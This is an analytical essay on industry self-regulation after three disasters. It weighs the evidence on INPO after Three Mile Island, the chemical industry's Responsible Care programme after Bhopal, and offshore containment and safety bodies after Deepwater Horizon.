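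Derivan accuses the official investigators of blaming the operators for following their training. His evidence on the main point is good, because about a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision and the manufacturer's own staff had defended it in writing. He has a personal stake, since he supervised the first of those crews. The Commission came closer to his view than he acknowledges, describing the training as deficient and the operators as conditioned to watch the water level. He also claims that investigators knowingly left out the manufacturer's ignorance to avoid raising doubts about other reactors, but this is speculation, as he partly admits.

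### What the accident cost

In 1979 the Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1.05 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor. About two-thirds of the middle estimate, $1.43 billion, was for buying electricity to replace the plant's output. The Commission warned that the total would be significantly higher if the reactor never restarted, and it never did. The clean-up alone cost about $1 billion and lasted until 1993.

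Other utilities also had to pay for changes to control rooms, instruments, procedures and training, which the NRC required across the country. The Commission's estimate includes none of that expense. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, with billions of dollars lost. Three Mile Island did not cause all of these cancellations. Utilities had begun to cancel orders several years earlier, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast.

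### How INPO works

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, attributes its founding to a shared crisis and the leadership of Bill Lee of Duke Power. The founders gave the other utilities an ultimatum that made membership mandatory in practice, though no law required it. When Ellis gave this account, all 26 American nuclear utilities were members, and their dues funded the institute.

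The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' motive. Because they shared a reputation, each had a reason to care about the others' plants, and they could inspect those plants through INPO.

Every two years or so, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities visits each plant for about two weeks. The people on loan know what a well-run plant looks like, and they take ideas back to their own utilities. The team judges the plant against standards that INPO's members helped write, which Ellis compares to an open-book quiz. Team members watch operators at work, review maintenance and training, and examine how the company's managers oversee the plant. The plant then receives a numerical grade, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.

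INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a yearly conference how their plants compare. According to Rees, a poor rating in front of one's peers is a powerful sanction. Confidentiality also encourages employees to speak frankly to inspectors, but it prevents neighbours and investors from seeing which plants are doing badly or checking whether INPO is strict enough.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Since the policyholders pay for one another's losses, they have good reason to charge a careless member more. This reduces free-riding, because a utility that neglects safety bears some of the cost before anything goes wrong.

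INPO also tries to fix the problem that Davis-Besse exposed. In 1978 the NRC, the manufacturer and the utilities each had part of the information, but nobody was responsible for making sure a warning reached the control room. INPO's analysts review event reports from all the plants, identify the important ones and tell members what to do about them. Inspectors later check whether the plants have done it.

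INPO cannot order a reactor to close, so the NRC remains the last resort. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, shows why the NRC's power to do so matters. For years, INPO's inspectors had criticised how the company ran the plant, and managers had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's chairman condemning its management, and an industry panel reviewed its recovery plans. In 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

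Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant. The company then had to satisfy its critics before it could earn money from the plant again, so INPO's opinion mattered more. The case supports Rees's argument that this kind of self-governance needs a government agency behind it. It also suggests that the confidential ratings protected a bad operator for several years.

The NRC, in turn, depends on INPO. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the NRC's. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, adds that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

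### Chernobyl and the world association

Sharing within the United States did not help plants elsewhere. In 1983, Soviet engineers found a dangerous flaw in the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up at the bottom of the core. The finding reached some officials and plants, but the designers did not correct the rods in time and the operators' instructions did not include the warning. The authorities had also kept secret a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

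In 1989 operators from the Soviet bloc and the West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges peer inspections and exchanges reports on events across borders. It took three years to form, compared with nine months for INPO, and it had to work with many national regulators instead of one. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was a member when a 46-foot tsunami overwhelmed the plant in 2011. Camacho notes that the accident set back hopes for new reactors in the United States and hastened Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power. The shared reputation that kept American utilities cooperating evidently extends to plants abroad.

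### What improved, and what else could explain it

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. Ellis's slides summarize the results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". The first pair probably refers to the percentage of their possible output that plants produced, and the second to unplanned emergency shutdowns per reactor each year. The last figure may mean that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. A clearer chart in the same slides shows that from 2007 to 2014, the median plant was available to produce about 91 percent of its maximum output.

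These improvements also save money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, a plant that went from seven shutdowns a year to none would save $70 million a year. A utility can therefore gain from better operation whether or not its rivals improve, so free-riding is less of a problem than it would be for a measure that only prevented rare disasters. According to Camacho, a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

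It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there are no American plants outside the institute for comparison. During the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the weakest plants. Changes in ownership also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with an increase of about 10 percent in nuclear plants' operating performance, mainly because the plants had fewer and shorter outages.

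The United States has not had another core meltdown, which is also evidence of improvement. The Commission noted that American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979 and that, based on the figures in the 1974 study, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected in that time. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then, and at one accident per 400 they would have had about ten more. The old rate was only a rough estimate, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The figures do not show which of the changes made after 1979 caused the improvement.

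The industry had at least one narrow escape, again at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers found that acid in leaking reactor water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure, had kept the water in. The corrosion had developed over several years, although the plant belonged to INPO and had NRC inspectors on site.

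The NRC had missed a chance to find it sooner. In 2001 it asked plants at risk of a related kind of cracking to inspect their reactor lids by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse wait until February. In a report that November, NRC staff acknowledged that continued operation could raise the risk above the agency's normal guidelines, but they thought the danger to the public was not undue. The report is quoted in a critique published by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group.

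The episode also shows that the usual indicators can mislead. A plant that postpones an inspection keeps producing electricity, so its availability looks better while its condition may be getting worse. INPO's inspectors are supposed to find problems that such figures miss, but they did not find the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Whether other industries can copy it

Ellis doubted that other industries could easily copy INPO. American nuclear utilities had all been through the same transforming event. They served separate regions, so they competed less than most companies. They also ran essentially identical technology and had few trade secrets, so an inspector from one utility could walk through another's control room without learning anything commercially damaging. People in medicine, oil refining and offshore drilling have looked at the model, and the national commission on the Deepwater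 Horizon oil spill recommended something like it for the oil industry.

The companies developing new kinds of reactor are now a test of his argument. They compete for the same investors and customers, use different designs that they want to keep private, and have never been through an accident together. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

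Their reluctance may be reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and many of the newcomers still have only designs. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, but that it would use INPO's practices in the meantime. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Eleven suppliers, including some new companies, already belonged to the programme, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Morris was less generous, saying that businesses question any cost that does not help them make money, and that newcomers have not yet seen what INPO saves.

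Insurers may push some newcomers to join INPO, because its standards help them decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. But the government may be weakening the other main source of pressure, NRC oversight. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and that Nieh has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. That argument is reasonable for a utility that INPO has inspected for decades, but not for a newcomer that hasn't joined. Peach Bottom also suggests that INPO has less influence over its own members when they don't expect the NRC to act.

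## The chemical industry after Bhopal: a safety programme without sanctions

At about 1 a.m. on 3 December 1984, a safety valve gave way at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and roughly 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, drifted over the city. Nobody knows how many people it killed. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives 3,800 immediate deaths, but cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 more over the next two decades. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* puts the toll at 8,000 to 10,000 on the first night and more than 25,000 by 1994. Many survivors left the city for good, so researchers lost track of them.

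None of the plant's three defences against such a leak was working. Staff had drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit meant to cool the storage tank. The scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and the flare that should have burned it had been out of service for three months. The plant was losing money, and its managers had orders to prepare it for sale.

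There had been plenty of warnings. A leak of another gas killed a worker in 1981, several more leaks injured workers in 1982, and a local journalist published articles predicting a catastrophe. According to Broughton, the local government knew about the safety problems but did not want to burden a large employer. Union Carbide ran a sister plant in West Virginia to much higher standards. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese companies refused to store the chemical in large tanks.

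Union Carbide eventually paid $470 million to settle the claims, and the families of the dead received an average of $2,200. Its shares rose 7 percent when it announced the settlement. Broughton cites a calculation that the company would have owed more than the $10 billion it was worth and insured for if it had paid at the rates American courts were awarding to asbestos victims.

### What members promised

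In 1985 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), started a programme to help plants and their neighbours prepare for emergencies. Canadian producers were developing a broader scheme, Responsible Care, at about the same time. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, date the American association's version of Responsible Care to 1988, but King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, date it to October 1989, when the members ratified it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count 45 countries whose chemical industries had adopted versions of the scheme by 2000.

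The industry was worried about its shared reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company could do little to improve its image on its own.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the way suppliers and customers handled chemicals. They prescribed practices without setting performance targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using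 less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote their 2000 study. Antitrust law restricted the penalties it could impose. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's INPO, by contrast, inspected its members and could turn to a regulator with the power to close them down.

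Some members ignored even the easy requirements. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the scheme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those answered every question, which is about 19 plants. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

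### Measuring the effect on pollution

Meanwhile, Congress had made some disclosure compulsory. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, partly a response to Bhopal, required companies to plan for emergencies and inform the public about the chemicals they used. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected annual reports from factories on their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals. Researchers could use these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with other companies, both before and after the scheme began.

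Andrew King and Michael Lenox, both business school professors, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms belonged to the scheme, rising to 160 by 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical's toxicity by the smallest spill that companies legally had to report. This was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

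Members were dirtier than other firms when the scheme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry. A second test compared each firm with itself over time and found no significant effect of membership, but this test was weak because it depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting theirs faster, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to firms outside it. They also consider whether members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Their models explain little of the variation between plants, partly because emissions often drop suddenly when a company installs new equipment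 and then barely change for years.

Slow improvement among members doesn't prove that membership caused it. A company struggling to cut pollution might have joined to get help, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

Researchers looked at firms with several plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company is already doing some of what Responsible Care requires, so joining costs it less. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too. The reason for joining had nothing to do with pollution in Louisiana, so comparing that plant with similar plants outside the scheme gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership. The method assumes that the company does not use what it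 learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant. If it does, the estimate makes the scheme look better than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase amounts to losing between three and four years of progress. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of their model. They did not find in either paper that the scheme had reduced the average member plant's pollution.

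### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

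This estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the raw accident rate was higher at member plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at non-member plants (1.12). The model implies that without the scheme the members' rate would have been 4.31, nearly four times the non-member rate. Members may have run more dangerous plants, but that is a very large gap to attribute to the kind of firm that joined. The result was also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

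The adjustment relies on the share of a firm's emissions that fell under strict federal rules for hazardous air pollutants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that firms with a large share had less to lose by joining, because they had to cut pollution anyway. They also argued that the share had no direct effect on accidents. Li and colleagues later used the same measure but expected firms with a large share to be less likely to join, because they already faced high costs. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they found only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants.

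They valued even the smaller figure at $180 million a year, based on $26 million in property damage per accident, which is probably too high for the falls and other routine accidents in the data. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. They suggest that the scheme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Federal process safety rules, which took effect for members and non-members alike in the 1990s, may have helped the rest of the industry do so.

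The benefit, if real, is compatible with the findings on pollution, because companies had different reasons to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. An accident can destroy equipment and raise a company's insurance and legal costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed safety reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to make them look at problems they had neglected.

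Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Some of the chemicals in the federal inventory were not regulated, so a company that released less of them might spend a lot and save nothing. Attention from the chief executive's peers could not change that. To the extent that the scheme worked at all, it therefore worked best where its members already had a financial reason to comply.

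This explains why membership might fail to reduce pollution, but not why pollution would rise. King and Lenox suggest that joining gives a company some protection from campaigners and regulators, and that the company may put less effort into cutting emissions once the pressure eases.

### Why poor performers join

The same protection makes a scheme without sanctions attractive to companies with something to hide. King and Lenox call it a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn something from differences in how companies respond to public pressure. But if all the companies adopt the same code and nobody checks whether they follow it, outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

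Suppose a company loses $10 million each time it is sued over pollution. Joining the programme costs $500,000 a year and halves that loss, because a member can show that it followed accepted practice. A clean company that expects one lawsuit every 20 years would save an average of $250,000 a year, less than the fee, so it stays out. A dirty company that expects one every four years would save $1.25 million a year, so it joins. If an outside auditor could make members fix their plants, and the repairs would cost the dirty company $2 million a year, the legal protection alone would no longer justify joining. Membership would then be some evidence that a plant was clean, which might give the clean company a reason to join.

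King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they polluted more than others in their branch, or if they worked in a dirtier branch. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The programme was also vulnerable to moral hazard, in which a company joins and then does not make the effort it promised.

Firms also had motives for joining other than the need for cover. Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names joined more often. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised. A company such as DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain from improving the industry even if others contributed nothing. King and Lenox also found no sign that, between 1991 and 1996, clean companies left or dirty ones rushed to join, so the scheme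 did not gradually fill with the worst polluters.

Responsible Care may still have given its members what they wanted most, which was protection from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm largely stopped depressing the share prices of others. King and Lenox observed that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving public perception without reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to protect the fish because their living depends on them. They concluded that such schemes probably need sanctions imposed by informed outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

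### Compulsory certification

The association was slow to adopt outside checks. In 1996 it introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not identify violations of regulations. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that federal regulation had caught up with its requirements, that the scheme was losing outside support, and that companies were distancing themselves from it. That June the association approved third-party certification.

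Research seems to have played some part in the decision. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his work with Lenox had directly helped to improve the scheme. In public, however, the industry defended its record. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported its reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The industry also pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative.

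From 2005, more than 20 years after Bhopal, members had to obtain certification, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. Economists later tested this change by comparing how results shifted after 2005 at member plants and at non-member plants. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole industry at once.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. The most recent of these evaluations, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. A 2013 working paper by the same three economists was apparently more favourable, since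 Li and colleagues cited it in 2014 as evidence that members cut pollution more than other plants after certification began.

The accident result is less conclusive than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 draft of the study, member plants had about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year. At that rate, the roughly 430 member plants in the sample would have had about 20 accidents in the six years after 2005. If certification had prevented a third of them, the difference would have been about seven accidents, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The emissions study is better evidence that certification achieved little, because every plant reports emissions every year.

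One likely reason is that the certifiers examine a company's management system, and a plant can have good procedures for setting and reviewing its targets and still release as much as before. The programme also still lacked the sanctions that King and Lenox recommended. Certification brought in informed outsiders, but Li and colleagues noted in 2014 that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

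The American Chemistry Council still presents the scheme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they don't show whether other companies did better or worse. In a separate council statement, Mitch Toomey, who leads the programme, said it removed the need for "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden".

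The EPA has proposed to rescind or limit the third-party audits required by its 2024 rule on chemical accidents. The California Attorney General opposes the change, arguing that self-audits may not be enough and that poor auditing has contributed to several accidents. The studies of Responsible Care give some reason to doubt that audits alone make plants safer, but they tested certification by an association that had never expelled a member. A company that fails an audit under federal law faces more serious consequences.

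## Offshore drilling: containment equipment built after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the rig, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven crew members died, and the rig sank two days later. The well, Macondo, lay under 5,000 feet of water about 49 miles off Louisiana, and oil flowed from it for 87 days. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission reported in January 2011 that the industry had spent billions of dollars on technology for deepwater drilling but "essentially nothing" on dealing with the foreseeable consequences of a disaster.

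### A near miss in the North Sea

Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, had dealt with a very similar emergency four months earlier. Drillers fill a well with heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. When they replace the mud with lighter seawater, a cement plug or some other barrier has to hold back the oil and gas instead. On 23 December 2009, a crew was making this change on another Transocean rig, which Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* identifies as the Sedco 711, working on a Shell oil field.

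The crew had tested the only barrier between the reservoir and the rig, and it had passed. The barrier then failed, and gas pushed mud onto the rig floor before the crew closed the well. Nobody was hurt, but Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million.

In an internal slide presentation about the incident, Transocean warned that tested barriers can fail and that the good test result had made the crew less alert. It also admitted that its well-control manual didn't adequately cover this kind of work. On 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout, Transocean sent a milder advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. According to the National Commission, Transocean said that neither document reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

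It is not clear how widely Transocean shared the lesson. Fox News carried a Wall Street Journal report that Transocean executives had discussed the incident in conference calls with managers aboard the company's fleet of nearly 150 rigs. If the Deepwater Horizon's managers took part, the warning may have reached them but not the drilling crew.

On 20 April, the crew tested the cement at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure above it to see whether anything would flow in. The readings repeatedly showed that oil or gas was entering, but the crew and BP's supervisors looked for other explanations until they persuaded themselves that the well was sealed. Federal rules did not require this test, and neither the rules nor the industry's written standards explained how to interpret it. After the test, the crew continued replacing mud with seawater and missed further signs of trouble for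 about 40 minutes.

Transocean has argued that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it happened at a later stage of work and involved a different barrier. The Commission called these differences largely cosmetic. Its argument is stronger, since the presentation contained instructions for crews to stay vigilant when only one barrier remained and to know the signs of a leak. Nobody can be sure that the presentation would have changed what the crew did.

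The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that BP and Transocean had both experienced near misses whose lessons could have helped at Macondo (*Los Angeles Times*, *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, 2012). Unlike the people who reported the Davis-Besse incident, Transocean had recognised the danger and written it down, but it had not told its own rigs.

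### Eighty-seven days of improvisation

*Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission, describes what BP tried after the explosion. A blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and cutting devices, stood on top of the well. Only one of its five rams could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well completely. Underwater robots began trying to close the blowout preventer on 21 April.

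Nearly ten days passed before a Transocean representative realised that the engineers had been working on the wrong part. Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording the change, so the control panel operated a test ram that could not stop the flow. Meanwhile, oil, gas and sand were wearing down the equipment. On 5 May, BP gave up the attempt.

BP then modified a steel dome of a kind it had used on shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. It intended to lower the dome over the end of the broken riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig, and draw the oil up to a ship. On 7 May, gas from the leak mixed with cold seawater and formed hydrates, a slush of ice-like crystals that clogged the dome and made it buoyant. The 98-ton structure began to float up towards the ships before engineers regained control. BP had planned to circulate warm water through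 the dome once it was in place, but had not expected hydrates to form during installation.

From 16 May, a four-inch tube inserted into the riser collected about 22,000 barrels of oil (42 US gallons each) in nine days. The government later estimated that the well was leaking about 60,000 barrels a day in early May. At that rate, the tube collected roughly nine hours' flow.

The next attempt was a "top kill", in which engineers pump heavy mud into a well fast enough to force the oil back down. BP tried it three times between 26 and 28 May, and on the second and third days it injected pieces of tyre rubber and golf balls to obstruct the flow. BP's head of engineering later recalled that the method was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. The official estimate at the time was 5,000. Several government scientists came to think that the top kill failed because the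 real flow was many times the estimate and pushed the mud back out.

BP thought instead that the mud had probably escaped through pressure-relief disks in the well's steel lining. If those disks had burst, sealing the top of the well could force oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout, but because of this risk, it and the government now set the idea aside and concentrated on collecting oil. By mid-June two ships could together handle about 25,000 barrels a day, still well below the flow.

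BP finally stopped the flow with a capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that fits on top of a failed one. After rehearsing the whole installation on land, BP finished installing the stack on 12 July and closed its valves three days later.

The pressure inside then settled at a level too low to show that the well was sound and too high to show that it was leaking. That afternoon the government's science advisers agreed that BP should reopen the cap. Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook pointed out that the government and BP had already agreed to run the test for 24 hours if readings fell in this range. Overnight, government scientist Paul Hsieh used a photograph of the readings taken on a colleague's phone to show that a partly emptied reservoir could explain them without a large leak, and the cap stayed shut. BP finished a relief well that met the original well deep underground, and sealed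 Macondo permanently in September.

BP's rivals helped from the beginning. At least 35 people attended a meeting in early May, including experts from ConocoPhillips, Exxon and Shell. But the cooperation suffered because nobody had arranged it beforehand. One participant said industry experts worried about legal liability, rarely saw confidential data and joined conference calls without an agenda. BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's work. Two of its staff recalled that when officials asked what they would do if the government took charge, both said they would hire a major oil company.

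### What the spill cost

The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels had left the well and that about 4.1 million had entered the Gulf after BP collected or burned the rest. BP told the Commission that the 4.9 million figure was 20 to 50 percent too high. In 2015 a federal judge determining BP's liability for pollution fines found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf. By early 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. Companies with no connection to the well also lost money because the government suspended deepwater drilling across the Gulf.

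### The containment company

A week after the cap closed, the oil companies ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed an initial $1 billion to a non-profit company that would keep emergency equipment ready for any operator in the American part of the Gulf. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) dates the commitment to 22 July 2010. The new company, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), had an interim system available early in 2011, and by 2013 it had ten members and had invested more than $1 billion, according to the trade magazine E&P.

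MWCC's main device is a 100-ton capping stack about 30 feet tall. The company also has equipment to carry oil to ships if a well is too weak to seal. MWCC's chief executive, Don Armijo, said in World Oil's *Offshore in depth* that the company could deploy a cap within a week to ten days if it had clear access to the well, and that capturing oil too would take longer. MWCC kept its equipment at bases in Texas and Alabama and had about 70 full-time staff, many of whom had worked on Macondo. Nickerson (2021), writing for MWCC in *Technology scaled for any response*, says that in 2020 the company completed a system for wells with unusually high pressure and temperature.

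In July 2012, the new offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), made MWCC demonstrate that it could do this. The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Completes Deepwater Containment Capping Stack Drill* reports that crews took a little less than five days to attach the cap to a simulated wellhead under about 7,000 feet of water. The cap then passed a pressure test. BSEE called the drill unannounced, but the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* had told the public to expect one that summer, so MWCC had reason to be ready even though it didn't know the day. The crews also didn't have to deal with a burning rig or gushing oil.

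Even so, this is a large improvement over 2010. Macondo released about 56,000 barrels a day on average, so a cap fitted after ten days would have limited the spill to roughly 560,000 barrels, about a ninth of the government's estimate of the total. Even if wreckage and doubts about the well had doubled that time, less than a quarter as much oil would have escaped.

The government made containment a condition of drilling in deep water, which largely removed the free-rider problem that should have made such a company difficult to sustain. BSEE explained in 2015 that operators must show they have access to capping and containment equipment before they can get a permit. In July 2011, MWCC's then chief executive cited permits already granted on the basis of its interim system (Massey 2011). gCaptain counted more than 55 permits citing MWCC by the time of the drill. Operators could also meet the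 requirement by contracting with a rival service run by Helix.

### Whether the industry should have built it earlier

In 2005 nobody knew which disaster to prepare for, so it is partly unfair to call the delay absurd by comparing $1 billion of equipment with $65 billion of losses. Suppose the oil companies had listed ten possible disasters, each needing its own $1 billion of equipment, and had estimated a one in ten chance that one of them would happen while the equipment lasted. Suppose also that having the right equipment would save $50 billion. Preparing for all ten would cost $10 billion and save an expected $5 billion, so the companies would be right to refuse. If they knew that any disaster would be a seabed blowout, they could get the same expected saving for $1 billion.

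The designers of MWCC's system could also learn from BP's failures. A consortium formed in 2005 might have stockpiled steel domes, because they had worked in shallow water. And no cap would have saved the 11 men who died on the rig or recovered the oil that escaped before the cap arrived.

A seabed blowout was a known risk. Operators in the American Gulf reported losing control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009, and a Mexican well, Ixtoc, leaked into the Gulf for more than nine months starting in 1979. BP's drilling plan for the area named only one method of stopping a blowout, a relief well, which a BP executive expected to take about 100 days. BP's engineers thought of the cap within a week of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so the idea did not depend on the failures in May.

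Some of the most useful preparations would have been cheap and would have helped whatever had gone wrong. The industry can be excused for not building every possible device, but it should have made these preparations. The pressure gauge on the original blowout preventer was accurate only to within 400 pounds per square inch, while the gauges on the capping stack were accurate to within two. An up-to-date record of the preventer's plumbing would have saved days. A reliable way to measure the flow might have spared BP the top kill and the mistaken conclusion that delayed the cap.

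### The safety institute

Emergency equipment limits a spill after a blowout has begun. To prevent blowouts, the Commission wanted a body like INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body. The Commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said in August 2010 that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Michael Morris, who ran a utility belonging to INPO, claimed that with a similar organisation the oil industry would have shared the relevant lessons long before the accident. That is plausible for the North Sea near miss, but Transocean's failure to tell its own crews about it suggests that sharing lessons between companies would not have been enough.

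In January 2011, the Commission recommended that chief executives of leading oil companies set up and fund a safety institute. The institute's auditors would examine how each company managed risk, and the companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers. Outsiders would evaluate the institute after five years. If it had improved safety, the government might make membership compulsory for anyone who wanted to drill.

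The Commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, and from any other lobbying group. An organisation that lobbies against regulation has a reason to play down problems that might justify more regulation. The Commission also found that parts of the industry had resisted earlier attempts to tighten federal oversight.

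The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and placed it inside API. This was practical, since API already wrote many of the technical standards that offshore companies used and could supply staff and members quickly. But it disregarded the Commission's view that a safety institute had to be independent of API for the public to trust it.

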